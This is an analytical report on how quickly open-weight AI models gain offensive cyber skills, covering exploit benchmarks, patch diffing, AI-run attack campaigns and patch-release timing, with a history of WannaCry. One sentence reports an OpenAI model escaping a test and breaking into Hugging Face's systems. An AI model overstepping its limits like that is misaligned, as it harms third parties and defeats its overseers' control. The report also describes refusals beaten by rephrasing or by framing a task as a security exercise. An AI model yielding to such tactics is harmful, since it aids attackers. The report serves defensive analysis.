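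Running a model at a given level of capability also gets cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released about five months later. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. That pair is an extreme case, and the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12 between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both comparisons use advertised prices, which may differ from the actual cost of computing.

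Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. An attacker who runs such a model on their own hardware doesn't have to pay anyone per task, and no company can notice the attacks and cut the attacker off.

### Routes to the same capability

Open-weight release gives the capability to the largest number of people, and nobody can reverse it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and fix safeguards that fail, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that run elsewhere. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works to some extent, but users with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo this training in V4-Pro, because they got past its refusals by asking again a few times.

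A rival company can reach the same level of offensive capability within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview therefore did little to keep this level of capability within one company. OpenAI could still block misuse of GPT-5.5, so a rival's release helps attackers most if the rival's safeguards are weak.

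Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. Users can *jailbreak* a model by wording requests so that it ignores its safety training. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, describes research in which hacker groups favoured DeepSeek's models, which refuse requests less often, but some groups had also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully.

Someone could also steal or leak the weights. Bernardi and colleagues mention Meta's Llama, which appeared online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. A theft could bring L close to zero for whoever gets the copy, and for everyone if the thief publishes it.

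*Distillation* requires less access than theft, because it needs only a model's answers. A developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate them. In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign developers of doing this secretly and claimed that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the claim about performance had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. If distillation explains much of the short lag, keeping a model private should lengthen the lag for its new skills, because outsiders can't collect its answers.

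The software around a model can also make a weaker model more dangerous by letting it run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that works for the government, argues that risk is better assessed for the whole system than for the model alone. Cheng and colleagues report a small but clear example from a test of exploit writing. With the test's standard software, only Mythos Preview took full control of any target. One other model did so for 2 of 41 flaws, but only with its developer's private software. The spread of capability by this route is hard to forecast because better software can improve models that people have already downloaded.

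### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones in general capability. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the data. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

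Even six months may underestimate L. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Companies also withhold some of their strongest models, which then don't count towards the closed frontier. L starts when the frontier first reaches a level, but the method uses the last day before the frontier moved past it, which can be weeks later. Averaging over every day makes the estimate longer, because the measured gap grows between open releases.

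AISI used two kinds of cybersecurity test in its July comparison. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The other was a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released slightly less than seven months before it.

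The headline estimate of a four to seven month lag leaves out the weakest result. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months on that test. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because there are few of them, and because a model may get stuck for lack of persistence as well as for lack of hacking skill. But the testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

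The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months. Across all subjects, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to a model from December 2025, a longer lag. Offensive skill can therefore spread faster than general ability, so a general index is an unreliable measure of offensive skill.

The newest measurement found a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch, October 2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's own figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months. Since the tests differ, the later figures don't show that the lag shrank and then grew again. With immediate deployment and the worked example's half-life of 100 days, a lag of six to seven months leaves 23% to 28% of systems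 unprotected when the capability arrives, compared with 43.5% for a lag of four months.

All these figures are for capability levels that open models have already matched. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Forecasts for models like Mythos

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic forecast 6 to 12 months for models like Mythos, or from late November 2026 to May 2027. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, gave a shorter period of three to five months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, as estimating that open models might be five to seven months behind.

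Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights after two weeks of testing with selected security partners. That was less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats GLM-5.3 as the open model that reached the level of Mythos "by all measures". If so, Anthropic's forecast was about three months too long, and Palo Alto Networks' was about right.

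But GLM-5.3 doesn't reach that level by all measures. On ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, with two hours for each. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own result for GLM-5.3 as 130, with six hours for each. The two companies may have set up the test differently, but the extra time should have favoured GLM-5.3. Barry's result also suggests that GLM-5.3 is behind, because six or seven months before August 2026 was January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. On these measures, models of that class were not yet openly available, so GLM-5.3 does not refute Anthropic's forecast.

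Closed models kept improving in the meantime. In December AISI published results from a tougher simulated network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even with these caveats, the result marks the start of a new diffusion lag while defenders are still responding to the previous level of capability.

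### Each stage of an attack has its own lag

Much of the disagreement about GLM-5.3 comes from treating "cyber capability" as one thing. An attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and use the exploit in a longer attack. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could trigger known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress towards using those flaws inside the browser's protective sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it.

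Open models reached the easier stages first. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 slightly outperformed Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on CyberGym, which mostly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects. The gap between open and closed models is much larger when they have to write exploits.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most serious outcome is for a model to run code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest closed models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

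| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model | Reported by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reproduce known flaws (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | eWeek, from Z.ai |
| Progress towards an exploit (ExploitBench) | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | eWeek, from Z.ai |
| Build working exploits in six hours each (ExploitGym) | GLM-5.3: 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | eWeek, from Z.ai |
| Run any code on the target (ExploitBench) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Strongest models: 20 of 41 | UK AISI and CAISI |
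| Attack a network (The Last Ones, 32 steps) | Kimi K3: step 17 | Strongest models: step 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

The gap in exploit writing may not last. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% a month after that, although GLM-5.3's developer reported that last score. By October, Epoch's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

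Evidence on whole attacks is mixed. Kimi K3 usually got only about halfway through The Last Ones, but it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. One success may be enough for an attacker who can tolerate nine failures. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian site the-geek.ru, describes tests by the company Vals in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber system, which only trusted partners can use. An attack with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model.

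A more realistic test found a wider gap. In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for a flaw in PHP, the language most websites run on, and asked them to adapt it to a specific website. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working on a local copy but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours. Two other open models failed at the first step. The test covered only one exploit and one target, so chance may have affected the results, but the task resembles what criminals have to do when a published exploit doesn't work on their target without changes.

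The relevant lag depends on the attacker. A novice who relies on the model for everything has to wait until an open model can handle the hardest stage of an attack. An expert who can write exploits benefits as soon as an open model is good at finding flaws. A single lag L for all attackers is therefore too long for experts or too short for novices.

### From availability to attacks

Criminals also need time to try a new model, build tools around it and find a way to make money from it, though they show interest quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published the week after GLM-5.2's release, cites Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint Security, who said users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak the model. But he added that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware researchers had seen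 in real use were not very good.

Governments may adopt offensive AI faster than criminals do. Booz Allen notes that Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, so the attackers evidently did not need an open model that capable.

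Large-scale criminal use has been harder to find. The flaw behind Hacktron's test affected software used by perhaps two-thirds of websites. By 26 October, days after the flaw was disclosed, there had been much scanning and some successful attacks on decoy machines, but no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation. Hacktron suggests that attackers with only open models could not adapt the exploit to each target. It also points out that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, and that criminals risk prison. Cryptocurrency and paid access to AI models are easier to turn into money, so attacks on these may appear first.

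In early October, Lambert argued that the world would probably have been fine if Mythos had been open in April, because little public evidence of new harm had appeared more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of serious flaw disclosures and reported hacks later that month, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A month or two of quiet is weak evidence, because victims of espionage may not know they were attacked and criminals may still be learning to use the model.

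In the timing model, an adoption delay has the same effect as a longer L, but defenders shouldn't count on the delay because it could be much shorter in later rounds. Attackers who have already built tools around one open model may be able to switch to the next almost immediately.

### Should governments try to lengthen the lag?

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang think governments should keep AI that could cause catastrophes away from malicious actors. They compare this to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and they aim to prevent access indefinitely. As Toner describes their proposal, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks.

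Toner accepts their view of the danger and could support each of these measures as part of a broader strategy, but she doubts that the measures could keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach for long. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective. At the rate in the GPT-3 example, developers with a hundredth of the original budget could reach the capability after four years, and a government would have to police all of them.

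Her objection doesn't apply to controls aimed at the most advanced models. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they may limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. When she questions people who favour nonproliferation, many turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how long controls should last and how much surveillance a government may use to enforce them.

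The timing model gives some support for temporarily delaying a model's release. Extending the worked example's lag by two weeks, the length of time Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, reduces the unprotected share from 43.5% to 39.5%. Extending it by a year reduces the share to 3.5%, provided that owners keep installing the defence at the same pace and nobody else releases an equivalent model. The second condition is hard to meet. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models did not appear to cover open ones, and a US rule would not bind a Chinese developer.

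Restricting AI capability can also slow defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), limits on two companies' models blocked Hugging Face from using them in its response, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The incident shows that an open model can help a technically skilled victim, but it is much weaker evidence that one would help a hospital, which may not have anyone to run it. Access programmes for trusted defenders could help with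 the problem Hugging Face faced, but only for organisations that qualify.

Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. If AI advances very quickly, she does not "particularly like our chances". Rapid progress would also make nonproliferation harder, because governments would have less time to agree on controls before the capability became cheap.

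## How a published fix helps attackers

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. Comparing the program before and after the fix shows what changed, and the change usually suggests what was wrong. Security researchers call this *patch diffing*. For example, if the new version of a program checks the size of a file before opening it, the old version probably didn't, and many machines still run the old version. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that patch diffing used to be slow, specialised work, which gave users time to update.

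The *patch gap* is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users install it. For an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, the gap begins before users can install the fix, because its developer, Mozilla, adds the fix to the public source code and tests it before releasing it. For 18 fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between publication in the source code and release was 19 days. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, so outsiders normally see a fix only when Microsoft releases it, and the gap is the time users take to install it.

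### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, could exploit the patch gap. The test was meant to resemble an attack by someone unsophisticated with limited resources (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For each Firefox version, the model could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything more than loading the page.

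GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A criminal could have used the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Firefox has about 200 million users.

The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment for the model to work in. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. Someone who attacked a new version every week for a year would pay for the preparation only once, so the average would fall to about $3,000. A criminal gang could afford either amount, but an unsophisticated attacker might lack the money and skill for the preparation.

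A published fix also wasn't enough by itself, because Firefox isolates the process that handles a web page, and an attacker who takes control of that process still has to get out of it. In all the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined a flaw revealed by a fix with an unpublished one. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the model rediscovered the unpublished flaw each time. The six successes are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can exploit published fixes reliably, but they may all have depended on the same flaw in Firefox's isolation. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Later versions should be harder to attack in this way, though GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, may well find another such flaw.

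Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't think this is strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic did get GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, to build a Chrome exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). But Anthropic's researchers gave the model public information about a recently disclosed flaw and pointed it to another known one, so it started with both parts of the attack. GLM-5.3 may have failed in Epoch's tests because it couldn't find a usable combination of flaws.

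No provider's safeguards interrupted the Firefox work, and the model never refused. Epoch's researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could just as easily describe it that way.

Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment couldn't determine this because it didn't measure how many flaws the same models would help developers find and fix first.

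### Patches without source code

Private source code gives less protection than it used to. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published tests of AI models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each of which could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. For each flaw, the models received the compiled program from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the old source code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public notice. An attacker could have obtained or produced all of this on the day Microsoft released the patch.

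Claude Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It then built eight exploits that took full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to the public, triggered 15 flaws but didn't complete an exploit for any of them, even with its safeguards switched off.

Xiao and colleagues go further than their results when they conclude that one person with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview failed to complete an exploit for most of the 21 flaws, and experts had built the test environment. The exploits would also help only an attacker who already had some access to the machine, though that attacker would need only one of them to work.

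Installation is slow by comparison. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft update service that Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Owners who can't install everything at once may rely on Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited at least one, so the ratings may be a poor guide to which patches can wait.

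The same study included 18 Firefox fixes, for which the models could read the source code. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built eight exploits in about 12 hours. The exploits worked against the part of Firefox that runs code from websites, not the whole browser, so Epoch's later test was harder in that respect. Epoch also used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The two experiments are too different to measure how far behind open-weight models are on cyber tasks, but they are compatible with AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

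### A rumour and a real campaign

Attackers may not need to see a fix. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, wrote that his AI agents had found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. He could have used it well before the patch was public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, took this to mean that "a mere rumor" is enough for an agent. The evidence is one expert's account of one flaw, and it doesn't show how often a vague hint leads nowhere. The mechanism is still plausible, because even a vague hint suggests that a flaw exists and narrows the search for it. This is also a problem for embargoes, which require developers to share news of a flaw before its fix is ready.

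The AI-assisted campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, came after the fix. The vendor warned customers on 27 August 2026 that intruders were breaking into their servers, and released emergency patches the next day. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that the intruders had combined two zero-days. An attacker using hundreds of AI agents claimed a first victim on 31 August, three days after the patches, according to Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA*. Xakep's *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026) adds that AI helped this attacker study both the patched and the vulnerable versions.

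The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours, so most of the three days had probably passed before the work began. Even so, few owners would normally have installed a patch by then. After three days, 2% of systems would have it with the worked example's half-life of 100 days, and about 9% with the 21-day half-life implied by Abbasi's figures for flaws already under attack. The security company Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracked ran versions too old for any available patch, so their owners had to upgrade instead.

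Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports findings from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks. At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. More than half of the 395 victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base. But the attacker gained administrator rights over a victim's whole network in only 12 cases. In several networks, the agents did nothing more for days while they waited for a human decision. AI seems to have sped up the break-ins much more than the rest of the attack.

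The campaign is imperfect evidence that patches help attackers. Somebody had exploited both flaws before the patches existed, and by 31 August the security company Rapid7 had published a technical overview of them. The attacker could have learned from the earlier exploitation, the patches or the overview. Even if the patches did help, keeping them secret would have left every customer open to the original intruders.

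### Why the average can be negative

Mandiant's average time from patch to exploitation, which had fallen to an estimated −7 days by 2025, is a poor measure of how quickly attackers learn from patches because it includes zero-days.

Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, two of them as zero-days 40 days before the patch and eight of them 15 days after it. The average time from patch to exploitation is +4 days. If four of the ten are zero-days the next year and the timings stay the same, the average falls to −7. It falls because attackers used more zero-days, while they still took 15 days to exploit a patched flaw.

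A study of the patch gap is better if it separates out the flaws that attackers first exploited after the fix. Xiao and colleagues cite some older intervals between fix and exploit. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 such flaws, known as n-days, took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after the patch in 2017, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch in 2023. In 2026, the AI-assisted PaperCut attacker struck three days after the patches, and Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour.

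The time needed to write an exploit has almost certainly fallen, but these cases don't reliably show how fast. The older ones are real attacks or exploits that people chose to write, while most of the new ones are laboratory tests. In a real campaign, attackers also need time to find targets and avoid detection.

### How much a weekly release helps

The danger before a release depends on how long the fix is visible and how quickly attackers can use it. Suppose that a developer releases an update every T days and that a fix becomes visible at a random time between releases. The wait for the next release is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to T days. If attackers need e days to write an exploit, they can use it for whatever remains of the wait after those e days. When e is shorter than T, the mean exposure before release is

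(T − e)² / (2T)

and when e is longer, it is zero.

Suppose software is released weekly and attackers need two days to turn a published fix into an exploit. They finish before the next release if the fix appears in the first five days of the cycle, which has a probability of 5/7. In those cases they have the exploit for an average of 2.5 days before the release, so the mean exposure across all fixes is 5/7 × 2.5, or about 1.8 days.

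| Time between releases | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes half a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 days | 3.5 days | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 14 days | 0 | 5.1 days | 6.5 days |
| 7 days | 0 | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0.1 days |

When exploits took two weeks to develop, releasing every two weeks was enough to eliminate exposure before release. Now even weekly releases leave a few days of exposure. Epoch's experiment had a time limit of two days, and GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took half a day.

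The averages in the table are for a single fix, but an attacker can choose among all visible fixes. In Epoch's experiment, a usable fix was already public on the day of each Firefox release. If releases are weekly and an exploit takes two days to develop, an attacker with such a fix on release day could target the newest version for five days out of seven. If the exploit takes half a day, the attacker could do so for six and a half days.

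The formula also assumes that every fix goes into the next release. With the four-week cycle Firefox used at the time of Anthropic's study, the median wait would then be 14 days. The measured median of 19 days suggests that many fixes missed a release, perhaps because they were still in testing. Moving those fixes from beta to release more quickly, as Ament and colleagues advise, could help as much as a shorter cycle.

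Users then have to install the update, which Firefox downloads automatically but applies only after a restart. If every user takes three days, the mean exposure with weekly releases rises from 1.8 to 4.5 days for an exploit that takes two days to develop, and from 3.0 to 6.0 days for one that takes half a day. Daily releases would reduce the 6.0 days to 3.0. If users instead take 15 days, the median that Nappa and colleagues found for Chrome in much older data, switching from weekly to daily releases reduces exposure to the half-day exploit only from 18 days to 15. Very fast releases therefore remove a larger share of the exposure when users install updates quickly.

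### Hiding fixes or releasing them sooner

Mozilla already withholds some information that would help attackers by ordinarily keeping detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026) describe the rule as waiting until the majority of users have received the update. Read literally, that rule would let Mozilla open the reports at 51% coverage, when almost half of users would still be exposed.

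Mozilla also withholds some *regression tests* until it has distributed the fix. These tests check that a flaw hasn't come back, and they can reveal how to trigger it, as Thomas notes in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Withholding them probably slows some attackers, but it wouldn't have stopped Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers removed the tests from the material they gave the model, and it still triggered 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws.

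Developers could keep the fix itself private until release. Attackers then couldn't study it before release, but they could still study the released program, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. The fix would also have to stay out of public beta versions, so fewer people would test it and a faulty fix would be more likely to reach everyone.

Secrecy is especially awkward for open-source projects, where outsiders normally read and discuss proposed changes. A large project like Firefox can run a private process alongside the public one, but a small project may have nobody to run one. Many Linux users get Firefox from their distribution's package manager rather than from Mozilla. If the distribution learns of the fix only on release day, its users may get the update late, but if Mozilla tells it earlier, more people know about the flaw and a rumour becomes more likely.

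On 29 October Mozilla explained another plan, which is to release fixes for different layers of defence at different times. An attacker who learns from one fix how to take over a page's process would then be less likely to find a simultaneous fix that shows how to escape from it. Ament and colleagues recommend something similar. Staggering fixes would not have stopped the attacks in their experiment, because GLM-5.3 found the way out without a published fix. Postponing a fix also leaves the flaw open to anyone who already knows about it, and the timing becomes hard to arrange with hundreds of fixes. Mozilla fixed more than 420 flaws in one month of 2026, compared with 31 in the same period a year earlier, according to Clubic's *Firefox : bientôt des mises à jour toutes les 2 semaines*.

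Releasing faster avoids most of the problems of secrecy. In September 2026 Firefox began releasing a main version every two weeks instead of every four. Counting the smaller updates in between, Firefox and Chrome now both ship about once a week. Mozilla expects the shorter cycle to help its developers too, since they will less often have to add an urgent fix to a version already frozen for release. But it also leaves less time to notice mistakes. TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* reports complaints from users that Firefox will now break things twice as quickly, and Mozilla calls the schedule an experiment. Weekly releases would be much harder for a volunteer project without automated testing, and daily ones may not be feasible.

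According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy has proposed combining private development and continuous releases with virtual patching by the companies that deliver web traffic. Virtual patching could protect some websites before their owners install anything, but it would do little for a browser user who visits a malicious page. Xiao and colleagues favour reducing the number of flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. This would help against zero-days as well as n-days, but it is likely to take years for old programs with millions of lines of code. Until then, developers will keep publishing fixes that attackers can read.

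## Fixes not installed in time: WannaCry, NotPetya and Log4Shell

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Two very damaging worms later used the flaw, WannaCry after 59 days and NotPetya after 105. Their makers did not have to work out the flaw from the fix, because on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a ready-made exploit reportedly from the US National Security Agency. Owners of Windows computers therefore had only 31 days to install the fix before the exploit became available to everyone.

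| Day | Date in 2017 | Event |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 14 March | Microsoft releases the fix |
| 3 | 17 March | English health organisations receive a first alert to install it |
| 31 | 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue; separately, attackers hide a backdoor in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program |
| 45 | 28 April | Health organisations receive a second alert |
| 59 | 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide |
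| 62 | 15 May | A second M.E.Doc update carries the backdoor |
| 100 | 22 June | A third M.E.Doc update carries it |
| 105 | 27 June | NotPetya spreads from M.E.Doc's customers |

### WannaCry in the NHS

WannaCry locked computers and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. The report covers England's National Health Service (NHS), which the attack did not specifically target.

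The start delay was short. Three days after Microsoft released the fix, NHS Digital, which ran national IT services for the NHS, told organisations to install it. But it couldn't compel them to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out who had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and related services, and none had passed. Organisations also had many other alerts to deal with. After the attack, national bodies asked boards to make sure they had acted on all 39 of NHS Digital's alerts from March to May, or about three a week.

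The first trusts reported problems late in the morning of 12 May. WannaCry locked devices at 34 trusts and 595 GP (family doctor) practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some of them had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice came too late. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to patients, although the NHS cancelled urgent referrals for at least 139 people who might have had cancer.

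The main failure was slow patching of supported machines rather than old software. The National Audit Office reports that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and owners could have patched in March. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches. Some of these were MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. Microsoft issued an XP patch immediately after the attack, about two months after the fix for supported versions. In the timing model with a half-life of 100 days, lowering the coverage ceiling from 100% to 95% raises the unpatched share on day 59 only from 66% to 68%.

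Trusts could also have protected unpatched machines by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, as calling the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and saying basic security practice could have prevented it. His judgment seems fair for Windows 7 computers but is less fair for a scanner whose manufacturer controlled the software, since isolating the scanner from the network could force staff to move its results by hand.

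Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it locked the computer only if the attempt failed. A security researcher registered the address on the evening of 12 May, which ended the attack early. A difference of hours seems to have affected which NHS trusts were infected. Of the 34 that were, 29 were in two regions of England, which NHS England believes was because WannaCry reached those regions before the researcher registered the address.

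Registering one address protected both patched and unpatched computers without any action by their owners. No one could have planned to rely on this, because it depended on the attackers' choice to make WannaCry check that address. They could have released a new version without the check, and unpatched machines would have been exposed again.

### Why patched machines fell to NotPetya

When NotPetya struck on 27 June, owners had had another 46 days since WannaCry to install the fix, and an obvious reason to hurry. NotPetya still caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across at least 65 countries, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources for the US Department of Energy.

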